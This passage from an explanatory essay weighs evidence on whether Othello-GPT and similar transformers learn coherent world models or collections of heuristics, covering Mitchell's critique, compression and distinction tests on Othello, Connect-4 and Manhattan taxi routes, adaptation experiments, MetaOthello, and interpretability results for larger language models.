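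The network does encode one ingredient of the step-by-step method, which is the set of discs the latest move flipped. Nanda and colleagues tested whether it uses this information by erasing the "flipped" mark from one disc. The predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal if that disc had not flipped, and the average number of errors relative to that board fell from 1.686 to 0.486. But working out which discs a move flips requires information about who owned them beforehand, which depends on earlier flips. According to the commenter, the network has to rely on information about the past that is "probably true based on heuristics, but not necessarily true". Another participant in the discussion, who had also tried to work out the best method available to such a network, found it plausible that Othello-GPT was already close to it.

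A shortage of sequential steps is a good explanation of why the network would use heuristics, but it doesn't refute Mitchell, whose claim is about what the network has learned, not what it could have learned. It does make Othello-GPT a less reliable guide to larger models, because if the heuristics come from this shortage, we can infer little from them about what a network can learn from sequences in general. A language model can gain more steps by writing out its working and continuing from it, whereas Othello-GPT can write only moves.

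The students were concerned that the network seems far too large for its task. A model of the same size can learn chess, whose game tree they estimated to be nearly 10^100 times larger than Othello's. They thought Othello-GPT had enough capacity to memorise a great many rules, whereas a smaller model might have to find real algorithms. This is close to Mitchell's conjecture that people form abstract models because their memory is limited and their thinking is slow.

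The two explanations imply different remedies. A person has little room for storing rules but can take as many steps as the game requires, while Othello-GPT has plenty of room but only eight layers. Shrinking the network would limit its memory, but if it also lost layers, a step-by-step method would be even less feasible. A network with fewer neurons in each layer and many more layers would be a fairer test of Mitchell's conjecture. One commenter suggested something similar, a "skinny" network trained on a smaller but more varied set of games.

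### Can a bag of rules be a world model?

Mitchell presents heuristics and abstract models as alternatives, although she thinks people use both. The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz argue that a single network can also contain both. They distinguish three kinds of understanding. A network has conceptual understanding when it forms a single internal feature for the many ways something can appear. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it represents the current state of things and tracks changes. It has principled understanding when it finds a compact mechanism that connects many separate facts. They think simpler heuristics continue to operate alongside all three, so the useful question is which mechanisms handle a particular task.

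By this scheme, there is a good case that Othello-GPT has state-of-the-world understanding of the board, since it tracks who owns each disc and uses that information. The students' report is evidence against principled understanding, which is roughly what Mitchell is asking for when she demands abstraction. The two findings are compatible.

Beckmann and Queloz also give a reason to doubt that spare capacity always leads to heuristics. In grokking, a network apparently memorises its training data for a long time, then abruptly begins to do well on new examples. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time, as if it had replaced many memorised cases with something more general. Training can therefore produce compact solutions even in a network with room to memorise, but this doesn't show that Othello-GPT learned one.

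Another commenter on the students' report raised a more basic difficulty, that of recognising an algorithm inside a network. Textbook circuits for adding two numbers in a few parallel steps consist of simple logical operations, none of which looks like addition. Similarly, if a short program that checks for legal moves were rewritten to run all its checks at once, it would look like many unrelated local rules. The commenter borrowed a criterion from the theory of circuits, under which a collection of circuits counts as one algorithm if a short description can generate the right circuit for every input size.

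Applied to Othello, this comes close to Mitchell's question about the 10×10 board. The pattern neurons could be part of such an algorithm, because one sentence is enough to specify every pattern they need to detect. The A4 rule is less promising. The students report that it does not carry over to other parts of the board, and an exact copy would work badly in most places because the rule can skip checking D4 only because D4 is never empty. After a move at A2, the corresponding square is D2, which may well be empty. A short description could allow for that exception by adding a check wherever the last square can be empty. One traced example is not enough to tell whether the network's other rules vary in such an orderly way.

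## What tests of behaviour and adaptation show

Mitchell's suspicion about heuristics is partly a prediction about behaviour. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, she writes that a huge collection of heuristics can look like a human world model but prove "brittle when encountering sufficiently novel situations". Researchers can test this without knowing how a network works inside, by checking whether its predictions stay consistent over many moves and what happens when the game or task changes.

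### Why legal moves are not enough

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, treat a world as a finite set of states, with rules for which moves each state allows and where each move leads. A model has recovered the world if, after any history of moves, it allows exactly the sequences of further moves that the rules allow. They prove that a model does this if it always identifies exactly the legal next moves. But they use a game called cumulative Connect-4 to show that a model can identify them almost all the time and still be far from recovering the world.

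Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with 7 columns and *n* rows. They may choose any column that isn't full, and they play until the whole grid is full. The state is the number of discs in each column. Now take a "model" that ignores the game and gives every column a probability of 1/7. It can suggest an illegal move only when some column is full. If *n* = 1000, each column has 1,001 possible heights, from 0 to 1,000 discs, and only one of them is full. The share of states with no full column is therefore:

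(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 0.993

The model's next move is legal more than 99% of the time, even though the model contains no information about the board. Checking only the next move can't reveal this, because most board states allow the same next moves. If two boards differ only in one column, which holds 10 discs on one board and 500 on the other, the shortest sequence of moves that is legal on only one of them is 501 moves long.

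Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. They count a move as allowed if the model gives it a probability above 1%, and they run two tests:

- **Compression:** They take two histories that lead to the same state and sample 30 continuations that the model allows after one of them. The model passes only if it also allows every move in all 30 after the other history.
- **Distinction:** They take two histories that lead to different states and look for the shortest continuations that are possible after one but not the other. Recall is the share of the real differences that the model's predictions reproduce. Precision is the share of the differences in the model's predictions that are real.

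The Connect-4 model would pass every compression test, because it treats all histories alike, but its recall on distinction would be zero.

### A map of Manhattan with impossible streets

The paper's main experiment uses taxi rides. The researchers represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and turned each ride into a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". They trained transformers on three kinds of route to predict the next direction.

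| Training routes | Next turn legal | Location read by linear probe | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model looks excellent on legal moves and probes, the two kinds of evidence that first made Othello-GPT famous. Yet it failed the compression test half the time. It scored 100% when the researchers compared only the next turn, so the inconsistency appears only further ahead.

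Vafa and colleagues generated 6,400 trips with the random-walk model and tried to draw the street map its routes implied. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The map still contained streets that ran in impossible directions or had to pass over other streets. Occasional errors in the routes don't explain this. When the researchers added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

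They then forced detours by replacing some of each model's turns with other legal turns, chosen at random. Without detours, 99% of the shortest-route model's trips were valid. That share fell to 69% with 1% of turns replaced, to 8% with 10% replaced, and to zero with half replaced. The random-walk model still produced valid trips 97% of the time with half its turns replaced.

The compression scores depend on what counts as an allowed move. Lowering the threshold from 1% to one in a million raised the random-walk model's compression score to 0.99, but its recall on distinction fell to 0.11. No threshold the researchers tried gave good scores on every measure. The experiment is therefore direct evidence that a probe can accurately read a state from a network that behaves incoherently. It doesn't show that the network was using the location the probe read, because the researchers did not edit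 that location, whereas others had edited Othello-GPT's board.

Mitchell writes that transformers probably use heuristics to plan routes too. The Manhattan results are compatible with this, but they concern only the models' outputs, and many mechanisms could produce an incoherent map.

A similar gap appears in systems built with a world model, which in reinforcement learning means a component that predicts the next state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three such systems on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Two of them could earn high rewards even though their predictions were inaccurate just a few steps ahead. In a separate demonstration, the researchers added noise to a perfect simulator's predictions. Probes still read the state perfectly, but the predictions and the rewards got worse. A probe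 reads the state at a single moment, so it can't show whether a model updates the state correctly.

### Othello-GPT does much better

Vafa and colleagues also tested the two networks that Li and colleagues had trained. The last three columns give the share of games with only legal moves when the researchers replaced none, a tenth or half of the network's moves with random legal ones.

| Network | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) | No detours | 10% replaced | 50% replaced |
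|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 | – | – | – |
| Championship model | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Synthetic model | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The synthetic model, the one at the centre of the debate about probes, gets a nearly perfect score on every test. Even when the researchers replaced half its moves with the legal moves it had ranked lowest, 97% of its games stayed legal. If it relies on rules that sometimes contradict one another, the contradictions hardly affect its play.

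This is good evidence against the idea that Othello-GPT only appears to track the board. It is weaker evidence against a bag of heuristics, which would pass the same tests if it nearly always produced the right board. "Compression" here means that the network treats different move sequences leading to the same board alike, whereas Mitchell is asking whether the network's method is compressed.

The detours were also easier for the synthetic model than they seem, because it had trained on random games, and a game full of random detours is another random game. For the championship model, a detour can lead to positions that competent players would rarely reach. The test boards suited the synthetic model better too, because they came from 1,000 simulated random games. The researchers used only boards that at least two of those games had reached. Most of these were probably early positions, since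 random games soon diverge.

The championship model's compression score of 0.00 may overstate its failure. The model learned to predict tournament players' moves, and the route to a position may contain information about the players. A good predictor might therefore treat two routes to the same board differently, and it fails the test if even one move's predicted probability falls below 1% after only one of them. The model's collapse under detours is harder to explain this way, because that test only required it to choose legal moves.

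In both Othello and Manhattan, random training data led to more coherent models than purposeful data. Quantity is part of the difference, since the synthetic Othello model learned from far more games than the championship model. But quantity can't be the whole explanation, because the Manhattan model trained on simulated traffic had about ten times as many routes to learn from as the one trained on plain shortest routes, and was about 17 times larger, yet its compression score was no better. Shortest routes leave out most of the ways to travel through a city, while random walks include the possible moves from every corner. This fits Mitchell's speculation that varied environments push a learner towards more general models.

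### What the networks carry over to new tasks

Mitchell also wants a world model to be adaptable, which consistent play on a familiar board does not test. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested adaptation by giving networks small new tasks. They did not use Li and colleagues' Othello-GPT. They trained new networks of five designs, including a 12-layer transformer whose top choice was legal 99.9% of the time, and then did the following:

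1. They gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, chosen at random.
2. They trained the network a little further, on 100 examples, to predict the label from the list of moves.
3. They recorded the labels that it predicted for other move lists.
4. They repeated this for 100 sets of examples, starting from the original network each time.

An unlabelled board has no correct label. If a network generalises by board, it should give the same label to two move orders that produce the same board ("respecting state"), and it should often give different boards different labels across the 100 repetitions ("distinguishing state"). A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than the score of an uninformative model.

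| Transformer | Respecting state | Distinguishing state |
|---|---|---|
| No Othello training | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Trained on Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Training on Othello lowered the score for distinguishing state in all five designs. It raised the score for respecting state in every design except the transformer.

The researchers suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal next moves. They split the pairs of different boards by whether both boards had the same legal moves, and the transformer scored 0.458 on pairs that did and 0.625 on the rest. The other designs showed the same pattern. When the researchers trained another network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently had the correct legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on heuristics suited to their original task, and cite the students'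 report on Othello-GPT as support.

The test covers only 210 ten-move openings, all leading to one board. The researchers chose these so that a network couldn't do well just by noticing that two histories contained the same moves. Learning random labels is also an unusual task. A network that encodes a board square by square might reasonably give similar boards the same label, and boards with the same legal moves probably resemble each other in other ways. The comparison does not show whether the network groups boards by their legal moves or by these other similarities.

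On more natural tasks, Othello training helped considerably. The transformer predicted which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, against 75.4% without Othello training. It predicted whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half of the board with 96.5% accuracy, against 85.5% without. A list of legal moves would not be enough to answer these questions, so the network must have kept useful information about who owns which discs. It did not generalise by the board from a handful of arbitrary labels, but that does not show that it has no representation of the board.

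The paper's other main experiment is closer to Mitchell's example of the solar system. The researchers trained a transformer on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, even in systems it had not seen. After training it further to predict the force of gravity on each planet, they searched for the formula that best described its predictions and found a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. The same search recovered Newton's law from a simple model given the true masses and positions. In Mitchell's terms, the transformer could predict where planets go, as an orrery can, but showed no sign of the general law that a simulator would need.

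### The 10×10 board

Mitchell's own example of adaptation is playing Othello on a larger board. The closest experiment changes the rules and not the size. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, who thank Mitchell for comments on their analysis, trained networks with the same number of layers as Othello-GPT on mixtures of games. These included standard Othello and three variants:

- **NoMidFlip:** only the two outermost discs in a trapped line change colour.
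- **DelFlank:** trapped discs disappear, and a player may place a disc next to any of their own.
- **Iago:** the rules are standard, but the names of the squares are scrambled.

Linear probes could read the board in every game. The researchers also edited the board of one game with a probe trained on another. This worked nearly as well as using the matching probe, so the network seems to represent the boards of games with different rules in much the same way.

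The directions that encoded the board for Iago at first looked unrelated to those for standard Othello, with a similarity of 0.03 (1 means identical). After the best possible rotation, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. Chawla and colleagues conclude that the network learned an abstract structure that doesn't depend on the names of the moves. But since the directions match only after a rotation, the network may instead have learned the game twice and stored the two versions separately.

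Standard Othello and NoMidFlip can give different boards after the same moves. The researchers found a small group of components in the fourth and fifth layers that help determine which rules the network applies. Of the probability it gave to moves legal in only one of the two games, the network normally gave 48% to those legal in standard Othello. Changing the activity of these components could raise that share to 68% or cut it to 1%.

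These results weaken Mitchell's suggestion that Othello-GPT's representation is "quite specific to this particular version of Othello". They show at least that similar networks can use a common form of representation for several versions. But each network learned from 20 million games of each version, mixed together, so none had to adapt to a new game after learning an old one. The networks could also share heuristics as well as a representation of the board. For example, when the A4 rule that the students traced correctly detects a trapped pair on B4 and C4, it would work equally well in NoMidFlip, because both discs are outermost and therefore flip.

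The study uses only games on an 8×8 board, so it doesn't test Mitchell's example of a 10×10 board. Othello-GPT can't play the larger game as it stands, because its vocabulary has no tokens for the 36 extra squares and its input is too short for 96 moves. Researchers would have to extend the network and train it on some larger games. Even a network with an ideally abstract model of Othello would need these examples, since a new token doesn't indicate where its square is. A fair test would be whether Othello-GPT could learn the larger game from far fewer examples than a new network would need. A general rule for trapping discs would help it do so much more than a collection of local rules would.

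### From Othello to language models

Like the championship model, language models train on purposeful choices, because people do not pick words at random from all the permissible ones. The synthetic model behaves coherently, but its training data is less like human text, so its success is a weak basis for claims about LLMs. The championship model's failure is not a reliable guide either, because LLMs train on far more varied material, including explanations of rules and descriptions of places.

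Direct tests of LLMs have so far been small, and many, including the two described here, used models that are now well behind the best available. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle when the clues fully determined the answer, but scored only 0.21 on compression. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 moments and the gravitational force at ten of them, without saying that these ten numbers were forces. The models had to predict the remaining values, and most of their predictions were poor. This shows that they did not recognise Newton's law in unlabelled data from five solar systems, but it does not show whether they could apply the law when asked.

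Studies of the internal workings of LLMs give mixed evidence, as they do for Othello-GPT. Researchers who examined how several LLMs do arithmetic traced most of the models' accuracy to an unordered collection of heuristics, such as a neuron firing when a number falls within a certain range. This supports Mitchell, who suggests that LLMs probably use heuristics for arithmetic too.

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of more orderly representations in a small Llama 3.2 model. When the model was given sentences such as "The cup is above the table", linear probes identified the spatial relation almost perfectly. The researchers also report that adding the direction for a relation to the activations steered the model's answers towards it. When they reduced the activations to a few dimensions, the direction for a diagonal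 such as "above and left" nearly matched the sum of the directions for its two parts, with an average similarity of 0.99, but in the full activations the similarity was only about 0.4. The prompts also stated the relations outright, whereas Othello-GPT has to work out who owns each disc.

The tests of compression and distinction would be difficult to extend to ordinary language, because they require a complete description of the possible states and what can follow each one. Vafa and colleagues call this requirement their method's main limitation. Researchers can write such a description for Othello, a street map or a seating puzzle, but not for the human hopes and motivations that Sutskever included in his claim about language models.
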